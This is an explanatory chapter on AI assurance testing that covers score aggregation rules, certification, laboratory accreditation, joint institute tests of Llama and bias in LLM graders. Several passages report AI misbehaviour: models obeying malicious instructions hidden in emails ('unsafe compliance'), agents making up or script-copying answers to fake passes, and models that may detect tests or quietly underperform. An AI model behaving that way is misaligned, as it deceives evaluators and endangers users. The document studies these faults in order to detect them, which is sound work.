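The weights in this formula set how much gain on one score makes up for a loss on another, not how important each score is. With equal weights, a gain of 0.01 on any score makes up for a loss of 0.01 on any other. The laboratory would therefore accept 20 more wrong decisions in 2,000 in exchange for lowering ε by 0.1. A lender who wouldn't accept that trade needs different weights.

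Modest changes in the weights can break the tie. Model A wins by 0.823 to 0.812 if accuracy counts double, while Model B wins by 0.800 to 0.772 if accuracy under attack counts double. Deniz and colleagues saw similar reversals when they reweighted their scores for language models. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) says that weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and the designer. It argues that whoever sets them should declare and justify them in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can compare providers.

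Declaring the weights isn't enough if the scales are arbitrary. Suppose the laboratory had divided ε by 5 instead of 10. The privacy scores would be 0.54 and 0.34, and Model A would win by 0.758 to 0.738 with the same models and weights. Nothing in the mathematics of differential privacy favours 10 over 5. Similarly, someone could reasonably argue that an accuracy of 0.62 should count as zero, because approving everyone achieves that on this test set. This change would also put Model A ahead.

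The number of scores for each property also acts as a hidden weight. DecodingTrust, a set of tests for language models, has eight scores, and three measure some kind of robustness, so robustness makes up three-eighths of a simple average. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, combined and reweighted the three before comparing robustness across two sets of tests.

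The results for explanations don't fit on the scale. The faithfulness test measured two changes in the credit model's score, and neither change has a natural maximum. The laboratory could grade explanations as poor, fair or good and score these as 1, 2 and 3, but averaging the scores would assume that the step from poor to fair is the same size as the step from fair to good. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to averaging criteria such as interpretability. Leaving explanations out of the average doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives them a weight of zero.

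An average is also uncertain when the scores in it are uncertain. The interval for Model A's approval ratio runs from about 0.64 to 0.88. That range alone could put the average anywhere between 0.78 and 0.83, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over another model means little.

### How an average can hide a failure

Better weights can't fully solve the problem. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted average of two or more criteria can rank a system higher even though it is worse on a critical one:

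1. Choose the critical criterion and call its weight *w*. Since the other criteria have some weight, *w* is less than 1.
2. Let system X score 0 on the critical criterion and 1 on everything else. Its average is 1 − *w*.
3. Let system Y score *b* on every criterion, where *b* is above 0 but below 1 − *w*. Its average is *b*.
4. X has the higher average, because 1 − *w* is greater than *b*. But X scored 0 on the critical criterion and Y scored *b*, so X is worse where it matters most.

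With five equal weights, X averages 0.80, so it would rank above a system that scored 0.79 on everything, even if X's zero was for privacy and it revealed every borrower's file. Giving privacy more weight makes such results rarer but doesn't rule them out. With a weight of 0.9 on privacy, X averages 0.10 and still ranks above a system that scores 0.09 on everything, though few buyers would be choosing between two systems that bad.

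Milder cases are more likely in practice. With five equally weighted criteria, a fall of 0.40 on one leaves the average unchanged if each of the other four rises by 0.10.

Lonkar writes about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read characters can hide the one mistake that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from political philosophy. It borrows from theories of welfare in which people need several distinct things, and more of one can't make up for a lack of another. It accepts that a composite score may help summarise broad performance, but warns that the score can hide failures on individual dimensions.

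### Taking the lowest score

The minimum rule prevents this kind of masking by scoring a system on its worst result:

*S* = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₖ)

Model B wins by 0.67 to 0.61. But this rule depends even more on the scales than the average does, because it compares scores on different criteria directly. When the laboratory divides ε by 5, privacy becomes the lowest score for both models and Model A wins by 0.54 to 0.34. The rule also ignores every score except the lowest, so Model A's accuracy could fall from 0.92 to 0.62, no better than approving everyone, without changing its overall score.

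The minimum makes most sense when a weakness in one criterion limits what the others can achieve, as in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The paper grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three features, one of which is the evidence available to the auditor. When the evidence stayed at grade 1, raising either of the other features from 1 to 3 did not improve detection of the hardest type of fault. Two of the four fault types left no record, so even a better auditor had nothing to examine. Average detection still rose by 5.8 points for one feature and 19.2 for the other, so a score based on averages would have risen with both changes.

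Accuracy and privacy are not linked in this way. A model that leaks data can still make accurate lending decisions, so there is less reason to use its privacy score as the score for the whole system.

Multiplying the three grades is another cautious rule, because one very low grade sharply reduces the product, though the others still count. When the same researchers ranked all 64 combinations of grades, the minimum tracked average detection fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and the product did slightly better, at 0.88. For the two lending models, the products are 0.31 and 0.33, which puts Model B slightly ahead.

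Some official frameworks for assessing AI risk use a version of the minimum. The German Data Ethics Commission's "criticality pyramid" and the Alan Turing Institute's framework on human rights, democracy and the rule of law both set the overall risk at the highest level found on any dimension. The VCIO model, another German scheme, averages its scores instead. Fixed formulas like these make results easy to repeat and compare, but they don't adjust the weights to the application. Many other frameworks have no formula and leave more to the assessors. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, for example, assessors do the final weighing in a written argument. Fixed weights for one narrow use, such as consumer lending, might be a workable compromise. Experts in that field could set them once, and assessors would have to explain any departure from them.

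### Gates

If *t*ₖ is the pass mark for criterion *k*, the rule for gates is

pass only if *q*ₖ ≥ *t*ₖ for every gate *k*

This avoids the problem of scales, because the laboratory compares each result with a pass mark in the same units. For example, it could set a maximum ε without converting ε to a score. But the rule assumes that a system that misses any one pass mark is unacceptable, however well it does on the other tests.

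The agreed pass marks are 90% for accuracy and 0.80 for the approval ratio, and a model must meet both. Model A passes only on accuracy and Model B only on the ratio, so both fail, whatever their averages. Neither model had to meet a pass mark for stability, resistance to attack or privacy. The laboratory can't fairly add one now that it has seen the results, but it can include one in the plan for the next round.

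Gates also need a rule for missing results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reviews the recorded results of AI agents and counts a task as trusted only if it passes four checks: regrading confirms the recorded pass, the answer has a genuine basis, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and repeated runs agree. If the grader can't be run again, the task fails the regrading check. The paper calls this "a gate, not a score", but it also reports each check separately because an unstable result and a false claim call for different responses.

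Every extra gate gives a sound system another chance to fail by bad luck. Suppose a system is good enough on five criteria, and each test wrongly fails such a system 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a system must pass five tests, each of which wrongly fails 5% of sound systems, and the errors are independent, nearly a quarter of sound systems would fail at least one test. With ten tests, about 40% would. To give a sound system a 95% chance of passing all five tests, the laboratory would have to cut each test's error rate to about 1%, which usually means testing on more cases. Fewer sound systems would fail overall if the errors tended to fall on the same systems.

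Allowing one retest after each failure would raise a sound system's chance of passing all five gates from 77% to nearly 99%. But if an unsound system has a 5% chance of passing a gate it should fail, a retest would raise that chance to almost 10%. The laboratory should therefore set its retesting policy in advance and report how many attempts each system had.

Lonkar applies each pass mark to the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, but warns that five separate 95% limits don't give 95% confidence that all five hold. To make that joint claim, the laboratory could use a 99% limit for each gate. If it only wants to keep bad systems out, 95% limits are enough, because a system that is truly below standard on one criterion has no more than about a 5% chance of passing that gate.

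Gates also don't distinguish a narrow failure from a severe one. Model A narrowly missed the pass mark for the approval ratio, but a model that approved nobody in the smaller group would get the same "fail". Gates also give developers no reason to improve a system once it has passed.

### A score after the gates

Lonkar's answer is to use both. A system must pass every gate and also reach a minimum average:

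pass only if *S* ≥ τ and *U*₉ ≤ η₉ for every gate *g*

Here τ is the lowest acceptable average, *U*₉ is the upper confidence limit on the system's error rate at gate *g*, and η₉ is the highest rate the client will tolerate. A laboratory can then use the average to rank the systems that pass, but a high average can't make up for a failed gate. Lonkar's work is theoretical and doesn't test the rule on real systems.

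A cap on the total is a softer version of a gate. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a framework developed during an internship programme at India's electronics and IT ministry. For each task, the framework gives an AI agent ten scores out of 100 and combines them in a weighted average. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. The framework therefore caps the total at 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to the tools' outputs or execution integrity (keeping to the expected steps) is 29.9 or lower.

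The cap makes the overall score drop sharply when the security score falls below 30. An agent with perfect scores elsewhere would get 94.4 overall with a security score of 30, but 30 overall with a security score of 29.9. The judge is a language model, so a difference of 0.1 may be noise.

A bigger weakness is that the cap prevents masking only within each task. The researchers then take a simple average across tasks, so high scores on some tasks can still hide low scores on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 hit the cap on two of nine tasks, one with malicious instructions hidden in an email and the other an attempted jailbreak. It averaged 95 on the other seven, so its final score was still 80.6.

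The detailed results also show problems that the totals don't. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 on the email task, but the framework classified its behaviour there as "unsafe compliance", meaning that it understood a malicious instruction and followed it. Two of the weaker models, Sarvam 105B and Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 57.6 and 45.7. The framework classified Sarvam's behaviour as unsafe compliance on four tasks, while Llama's most common fault was failing to understand the task. A buyer would need to fix these problems in different ways.

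The model ranking is weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also the top-ranked model.

### The Carnegie Mellon ratings

The assurance procedure that Kim and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University ends in one of four ratings, and the lowest result decides. The assessor grades 41 topics, such as data collection, monitoring and documentation, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The topics fall into five stages of the system's life, from the original proposal to monitoring after launch. The grades determine a rating for each stage:

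| Rating | Meaning | When a stage gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not enough access to evaluate | The assessor can't grade at least one topic |
| 2 | Below baseline expectations | At least one topic is lagging |
| 3 | Meets the baseline, but not best practice | The lowest grade is basic |
| 4 | Meets best practice | Every topic is intermediate or better |

The lowest stage sets the overall rating. A team could be industry-leading on 40 topics and lagging on one, such as documenting its data processing, and the whole system would get a 2. That may be too harsh, because the scheme treats every topic as equally important. The scheme also makes the top rating hard to reach, and each topic the researchers add makes it harder.

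Giving the lowest rating for lack of access discourages companies from withholding their worst data. If a missing result counted as neutral, withholding that data could improve a company's rating. But the four ratings aren't a scale of quality, because a rating of 1 means only that nobody outside the company could check the system, not that it is worse than one rated 2.

In their trials, Kim and colleagues interviewed four employees about the document-tagging tool, which the company had already withdrawn, and seven people about the housing tool, which was still in testing, including three who would use it. They learned of two problems that a laboratory measuring only accuracy and bias would have missed. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. One of the housing tool's users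 had wanted concrete information on its effects but had no way to get it.

The trials provide much less evidence about the rating rule. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and the paper's main text gives no overall rating for either system. If they had applied the rule strictly, both systems might have received a 1.

They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, whom they found partly through their own contacts. The experts heard a short presentation about the procedure but didn't use it. Most thought it sound and usable, though some expected assessors to disagree. One warned that errors could be "quite severe", and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Companies are unlikely to be more willing under a rule where one weak topic lowers the overall rating.

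### Ranking systems without fixed weights

If nobody can agree on the weights, the laboratory can try many sets of them. Steinle, who works at MITRE, calls this preference sampling:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Calculate each system's weighted average and record the winner.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Give each system a score equal to the share of draws it won.

The user can tilt the draws towards the criteria they care about, and more strongly if they are sure of their priorities. With no tilt, Model A would win about 53% of draws against Model B, so the choice depends on the lender's priorities. Dividing ε by 5 would raise Model A's share to about 65%, so the user still has to choose the scales carefully, even though the method doesn't require them to fix the weights.

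Steinle tested the method on published results for older language models. In one set of 21 models, GPT-4 ranked first in 45% of draws when the weights favoured no criterion. Mildly favouring privacy was enough to put a version of Llama 2 first, with 44% of draws.

A simpler alternative is to discard any model that another one beats on every criterion. This requires no weights, but it seldom leaves a single model, because most models are best at something. In Steinle's tests, it left 11 of the 21 models in one set and 7 of 8 in the other. It would also leave both lending models.

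Preference sampling counts only first place in each draw, so Baidu's ERNIE won 0.0% of draws despite having the second-highest simple average of the 21 models. Two similar models can also split the wins, which makes each look worse than it would alone. And because the shares always add up to 100%, one of the candidates will look good even if all of them are unsafe. The method therefore suits a buyer choosing among systems that have already passed the gates.

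Another approach is to let each criterion vote. This needs only rankings, so explanations could take part. Between the two lending models, Model A wins by three votes to two. With three or more systems, though, the votes can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found an example in published results for three language models on a logic test:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
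| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no ranking is consistent with all three majorities. The researchers looked for such cycles among measures of accuracy and efficiency and found at least one in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

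Averaging each model's rank across the criteria avoids circles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added a sixteenth model, Llama 2. GPT-3.5 then ranked above Claude 3 Opus, although neither one's results had changed. Similar swaps occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every fault of this kind. If there are at least three options, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can do all of the following:

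- produce a consistent overall order;
- put one option above another whenever every criterion does;
- decide between two options without regard to how a third one ranks;
- prevent any single criterion from always dictating the result.

The theorem is less discouraging in practice, because real criteria don't produce every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the systems can be arranged in a line so that, under each criterion, one system ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they checked. A laboratory can run the same check before it publishes a ranking. A laboratory that is only deciding whether one system meets its pass marks doesn't need a ranking, so the problem doesn't arise.

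### The case for a single rating

Buyers often need to rank systems, and many can't interpret an ε or an impact ratio. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that this lack of a comparable rating discourages companies from making trustworthy products. They compare the AI market to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and so won't pay extra for good ones. A company that spends heavily on safety then gets little in return. In a survey they cite of 56 people in venture capital, 73% thought that stronger responsible-AI practices made a company more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

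Papakonstantinou and colleagues model their proposal on LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Owners earn credit in areas such as energy, water and materials, and the total places the building in one of four tiers that a non-expert can understand. An AI system might earn an entry-level certificate for safety and transparency, then move up as evidence of its benefits accumulates. They hope this would keep companies from stopping at the minimum, as they do with pass marks.

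The researchers also answer several objections to certification. They argue that it would not demand too much new measurement, because leading developers already produce much of the evidence and only the higher tiers would require more. To those who would prefer regulation, they reply that laws often arrive too late and that certificates can fill the gap. The hardest objection is that buyers may not care, and the researchers concede that a certificate would have little effect unless purchasing rules, insurers and investors took it into account.

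A single rating has problems that these answers don't address. Models A and B would get the same rating, although a lender worried about fraud should avoid one and a lender worried about accuracy should avoid the other. Suppliers would also have a reason to make whichever improvements raise the rating with the least effort. Making Model A completely stable when incomes change by 1% would add as much to its average as raising its approval ratio from 0.75 to 0.78, and might be much easier.

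The lemons argument doesn't really require a total score, either. Buyers need results they can trust and compare, which they could get if every laboratory ran the same tests and published the results in the same table format. But a busy buyer may ignore a long table, or add up the scores more crudely than the laboratory would have.

Tiered certificates, each with its own minimum score on every measure, would address most of these concerns. For example, a basic certificate could require an approval ratio of 0.80 and accuracy of 90%, and a higher one could require 0.90 and 95%. Buyers would get a simple ranking, developers would have a reason to exceed the minimum, and a high score on one measure could not make up for failing another. Systems in the same tier would rank equally, which is reasonable when the differences between them depend on arbitrary weights. Some systems good enough for a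 higher tier would still fail its tests by chance, so the laboratory would need larger tests to award the higher tiers reliably.

Whatever label goes on the front, the report should include the full profile so that readers can apply their own priorities. For the credit model, it would look like this:

| Criterion | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% (95% interval 90.8% to 93.2%) | 90% | Pass |
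| Approval ratio | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.88) | 0.80 | Fail |
| Stability | 97% of decisions unchanged when income changes by 1% | None | Finding only |
| Accuracy under attack | 61% if every would-be defaulter lies successfully where possible | None | Finding only |
| Privacy | ε of at least 2.3, or 1.5 after allowing for sampling error | None | Finding only |
| Explanations | Named factor moves the score by 0.21, a random one by 0.06 | None | Finding only |

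The model fails overall because of its approval ratio. The lender can see from the same table that fixing the ratio would be enough to pass, but that dishonest applicants could still exploit the model.

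## Checking the laboratory's own work

The laboratory has failed the credit model on its approval ratio, and the lender may reasonably ask whether another laboratory would have reached the same verdict. Industries that test drinking water or steel have developed checks on their laboratories, but AI testing has only some of these checks so far.

### What established laboratories do

The main international standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that meets it uses documented methods, estimates the uncertainty of its results, guards against pressure over its findings and keeps records that would let someone repeat the test. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NATA in Australia, sends assessors to check that the laboratory meets the standard. Accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water isn't automatically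 accredited to test for bacteria.

Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends all of them the same sample without revealing the answer. One common way to score a laboratory's result, *x*, against a reference value is

*E*ₙ = (*x*_lab − *x*_ref) / √(*U*_lab² + *U*_ref²)

where each *U* is a 95% margin of error. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Suppose the reference value for lead is 5.0 ± 0.1 and a laboratory reports 5.3 ± 0.3. Its score is 0.95, which passes. If it had reported 5.3 ± 0.1, its score would be 2.1 and it would fail, because it claimed more precision than it had.

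| Safeguard | Testing water or steel | Testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documented methods | A standard fixes the steps | General guidance exists, but laboratories choose their own prompts, graders and settings |
| Stated uncertainty | Covers sampling, equipment and staff | Often missing, and usually limited to sampling error |
| Traceability | A chain of calibrations links each instrument to a national standard | No national standard exists for fairness or good advice |
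| Proficiency tests | Regular | Apparently no regular scheme |
| Comparisons between laboratories | Common | A few joint exercises by government institutes |
| Accreditation | Covers named tests | Possible in principle, but assessors need an agreed method to check against |

A laboratory can imitate some of this on its own. For example, it could keep an old credit model known to get exactly 1,700 of the 2,000 test decisions right, and run it before every new test. Any other score would mean the data or the software had changed.

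### When several laboratories tested the same model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore initially measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. If the pass mark had been 90%, as it was for the credit model, Llama would have failed only in Singapore.

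All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared their code and saved outputs, they found differences in how the software picked out the final answer and in how much the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

The UK and US results still differed by 1.6 points. Their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so the 95% margins are about twice as wide. With the US result as the reference, the UK's *E*ₙ is about −1.02, just outside the acceptable range. The formula is also too lenient here because the margins allow for luck in the choice of questions, which can't explain the gap when both institutes used the same ones.

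The results varied more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Method | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The institutes varied their prompts on purpose, so the difference between their results doesn't show carelessness. But a client who saw only "73.3 ± 0.4" would not know that another competent laboratory could report 82.7. The margin covers how much one laboratory's result might vary if it repeated the same method, but not the effect of choosing a different method.

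The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to always use the same scoring rules and graders when comparing models. It allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the best a model can do, provided that evaluators record each change and its effect. An assurance laboratory will usually want to test with the client's own prompt, since that is what people will use.

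*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise with nine participants. For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia started from common settings and then each varied different ones, so the results show the effect of the settings more than the level of agreement between the institutes. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, but raising the temperature made one of the two models less successful. Repeating each task reduced uncertainty up to about five attempts, and continuing to ten added little. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so for 57%, so two laboratories that ran each task once could easily disagree about which tasks a model can do.

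### The Centre for AI Measurement

Britain is trying to fill some of these gaps. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement under the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national institute for measurement science. NPL's *NPL to establish new Centre for AI Measurement* describes it as a future "independent national resource", and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts its government funding at £10.5 million. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026) lists the centre's tasks as speeding up the creation of testing tools, researching good practice and performance measures, supporting companies that develop assurance products, and sharing knowledge.

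The National Physical Laboratory set the official launch of the Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November. According to the laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will work on defining what a test measures, quantifying uncertainty and making results repeatable and comparable. The three institutes ran into much the same problems with Llama.

The centre is still choosing which testing problems to tackle first, and it ran a call for evidence from September to 9 October to help it decide. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that the centre asked assurance providers, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators what they can't currently test, what obstacles they face and where public support would help. The call focused on methods, tools and infrastructure. Better methods should make laboratories' results easier to compare,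 but they won't determine who chooses and pays the laboratory.

### Graders that are themselves models

When a laboratory uses one language model to grade another's answers, the grader becomes part of the measuring equipment. How reliable it is depends on what it is grading:

- *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. Two AI graders reached the same decision on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. For requests that hid their purpose, this fell to 92.4%.
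- *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examines replies to users who are deluded or distressed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three AI graders scored 0.74 to 0.86 against people when judging safety, but only 0.17 to 0.57 when judging empathy.
- In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three AI graders matched the experts' overall preference 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. The graders were also stricter than the experts about whether an answer met each requirement.

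The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two graders can agree by making the same mistakes. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of AI graders had a kappa of 0.71 with one human annotator and 0.81 with the other, while the kappa between the two annotators was only 0.68.

If the laboratory knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the score. Let *a* be the share of good answers that the grader accepts and *b* the share of bad answers that it accepts. Then

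true share of good answers = (measured share − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose a grader accepts 85% of a chatbot's answers. In a sample that people have checked, it accepted 98% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. The true share of good answers is then about (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40), or 78%. This correction is only as reliable as the human checks, and it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the full test.

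Those human checks should be blind. In the fraud and data-leak part of the joint exercise, the annotators could consult the AI graders' verdicts, which may have made the two sets of judgements agree more often.

Some grading models also favour their own answers. If a laboratory used one to compare a chatbot built on the same model with human staff, it could rate the chatbot higher even when the staff's answers were better.

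*aipsy-judge* (2026) uses a design that can expose this bias. Models from three developers wrote 3,000 messages, and a grader from each developer scored all of them, including those from its own family. For example, grader X might give its own family's messages an average of 8.0 and the rest 6.5, while the other graders give those same two sets 7.0 and 6.5. X scores its own family one point higher than the other graders do but matches them on the rest, which suggests a self-preference of one point. A grader that was simply lenient would have scored both sets higher. The researchers say they won't issue a verdict on any model's safety until a study with people has validated the graders.

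In *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026), Sankalp and Shlok Gilda propose treating any grade a model gets from its own model family as self-assessment, however many such grades agree. That is a sensible default, but a related grader isn't always lenient. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped to identify answers that agents had copied or made up. It was involved in more findings against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than against any other agent, and all 49 held up when the researchers checked them by hand.

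### Faulty test code

Ordinary software bugs can do as much damage as a bad grader. While building a system to test AI agents, Gilda and Gilda discovered that a mismatch between two programs had caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. Their routine software tests and inspection of the output both missed the fault, and they found it only by searching the database.

A laboratory can catch many such faults by testing fake systems whose correct scores it already knows. On the credit model's test set, a program that approves everyone should score 62% for accuracy and 1.0 for the approval ratio. One that always gives the right answer should score 100% and 0.77. One that refuses everyone should score 38%, and its approval ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero), so software that reports a ratio or a pass for it has a bug.

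Planted faults can test a detector in the same way. *Trust Layer* inserted correct answers into agents' work without any calculation to support them. Its software caught 36 of 38 when the answer simply appeared, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written it. A laboratory using this detector would need to report the 2 of 45, because a clean result is very little evidence that an agent didn't cheat through a script.

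### Systems that behave differently under test

Even a sound test can mislead if the system behaves differently during the test than in ordinary use. A language model might detect a test from its artificial setting or obvious purpose and behave more carefully than it would with real users.

A model that objected to a task's purpose might do worse work without saying so, and the laboratory would mistake its unwillingness for inability.

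To check for either problem, a laboratory can run each task twice, once as an obvious test and once disguised as ordinary work. This comparison requires many tasks. If a model would complete 10% of the graded items in one version and 16% in the other, the laboratory would need about 490 independent graded items in each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the gap. Reading the model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute, because that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer.

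The credit model can't detect a test, but a supplier that knows about the test could send the laboratory a more careful version than the one it sells to the lender. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated in a similar way, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced its diesel cars' pollution only while the tests were running. To guard against a substituted model, the laboratory can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file in use, or send some test applications through the lender's ordinary website.

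### Re-grading from saved records

If a laboratory saves all of a system's outputs, someone else can grade them again without rerunning the system. For the credit model, the laboratory would save the 2,000 applications, the model's scores and decisions, the repayment records and the exact version of the grading software. A second laboratory could then confirm in minutes that 1,840 of the decisions were correct.

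Laboratories can also re-grade saved trials to answer questions that came up later. The graders in *The Profit Alignment Problem* had seen the models' written reasoning, which might have swayed them. The researchers hid the reasoning and graded all 3,600 saved trials again. The new labels matched the originals 94% of the time, and the main effect hardly changed, going from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

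*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* took the saved work of five AI agents on a benchmark of professional tasks and reran the benchmark's own grading code on it. Between two and nine recorded passes per agent came out as failures, and one or two recorded failures came out as passes. Of 84 recorded passes put through all four of the paper's checks, only 19 survived (23%, 95% interval 15% to 33%). On a second benchmark, 76 of 180 did.

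Most of the rejected passes in the second benchmark failed because repeated runs gave different results, which re-grading alone can't reveal. Re-grading also can't detect wrong labels or a badly chosen test set, because the second grader uses the same labels and test set. A full check therefore also needs some fresh runs, and even those can give different results. When the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, its results varied on 25% of them. When they ran it five more times on 50 of those tasks with the same settings, its results varied on 46%.

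### When a result expires

A test report describes one version of a system, used in one way, at one time. Several kinds of change can make it out of date:

| What changes | For the credit model | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The lender retrains it on newer borrowers | Everything |
| The prompt or surrounding software | The lender raises the cut-off for approval | Everything that depends on the decisions, such as accuracy and the approval ratio |
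| The data | A recession makes more borrowers default | Accuracy and bias, on recent applicants |
| The use | The lender starts using it for business loans | Everything, under a new test plan |
| Known attacks | Researchers publish a better way to identify past borrowers | Privacy |
| The test | The supplier obtains the test records | Everything that used them, with new records |

Even an upgrade can change the results considerably. On the second benchmark in the *Trust Layer* study, the share of passes that survived all four checks rose from 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 47% for Claude Opus 5 to 57% for Opus 5.5. There were so few passes that both increases could be partly chance, but nobody could safely apply the old model's figure to the new one. A client that rents a model over the internet may not know when it changes, so its contract should require notice of updates.

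Gilda and Gilda propose giving every result an expiry date. Ratings by casual annotators might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months, and a mathematical proof indefinitely. An expired result would count as uncertain, not disproved. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that developers might rerun an easy test to refresh the date. Changes before the expiry date can also make a result outdated, so a laboratory should set both a date and a list of events that trigger a retest.

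Monitoring can provide some of those triggers. The CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the UK government's digital office, includes monitoring for change in its testing principles. The lender won't know for years whether new borrowers repay, but it can count approvals immediately. Suppose the lender normally approves 50% of 1,000 applicants a month. If it retested whenever the rate fell outside the usual 95% range, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Widening the range to three standard errors, or about 45% to 55%, would cut that chance to 3%, but the lender would miss some smaller changes.

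The lender should take the 50% from its first months of using the model rather than from the laboratory's test, which left out everyone staff had refused.

### Who pays, and who can publish

Adel and colleagues see independence as one of the main advantages of outside testing, because an evaluator with no stake in the outcome can be objective. But a laboratory that a developer pays has a stake, since it wants to be hired again. The developer may also decide what the laboratory tests, limit its access to the model and keep an unfavourable report secret.

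Secrecy is especially harmful when developers can choose their laboratory. Suppose a poor model has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory. A developer that tried five and published only the best result would have a 67% chance of passing at least once, even if every laboratory was honest. A public register that listed tests before their results were known would expose the unpublished ones. The three institutes that tested Llama discussed registering tests in a similar way and agreeing on how to report negative results.

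A contract can partly protect the laboratory by setting a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, guaranteeing the access each test needs, and letting the laboratory publish at least the scope and the outcome. The client may still have good reasons to keep some details private, such as personal data in the test records or an unfixed security flaw.

### Proposals for independent assessment

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to make these assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers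 could both comply even if one had a rigorous assessment and the other had a narrow one by a firm that had helped design the controls.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who can do the work. That is a reason to be careful about the proposed remedy, which includes minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. But the complaint is about what the accord leaves out, which anyone can check by reading it. Desai also warns that smaller developers won't be able to take part if assessments cost too much.

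The UK government's main approach is to help a private market grow. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values their contribution to the economy in 2024 at £1.01 billion. It suggests the figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI are reduced. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. More of them would give buyers more choice and expertise, but they would also compete for clients, and some might win them by being lenient.

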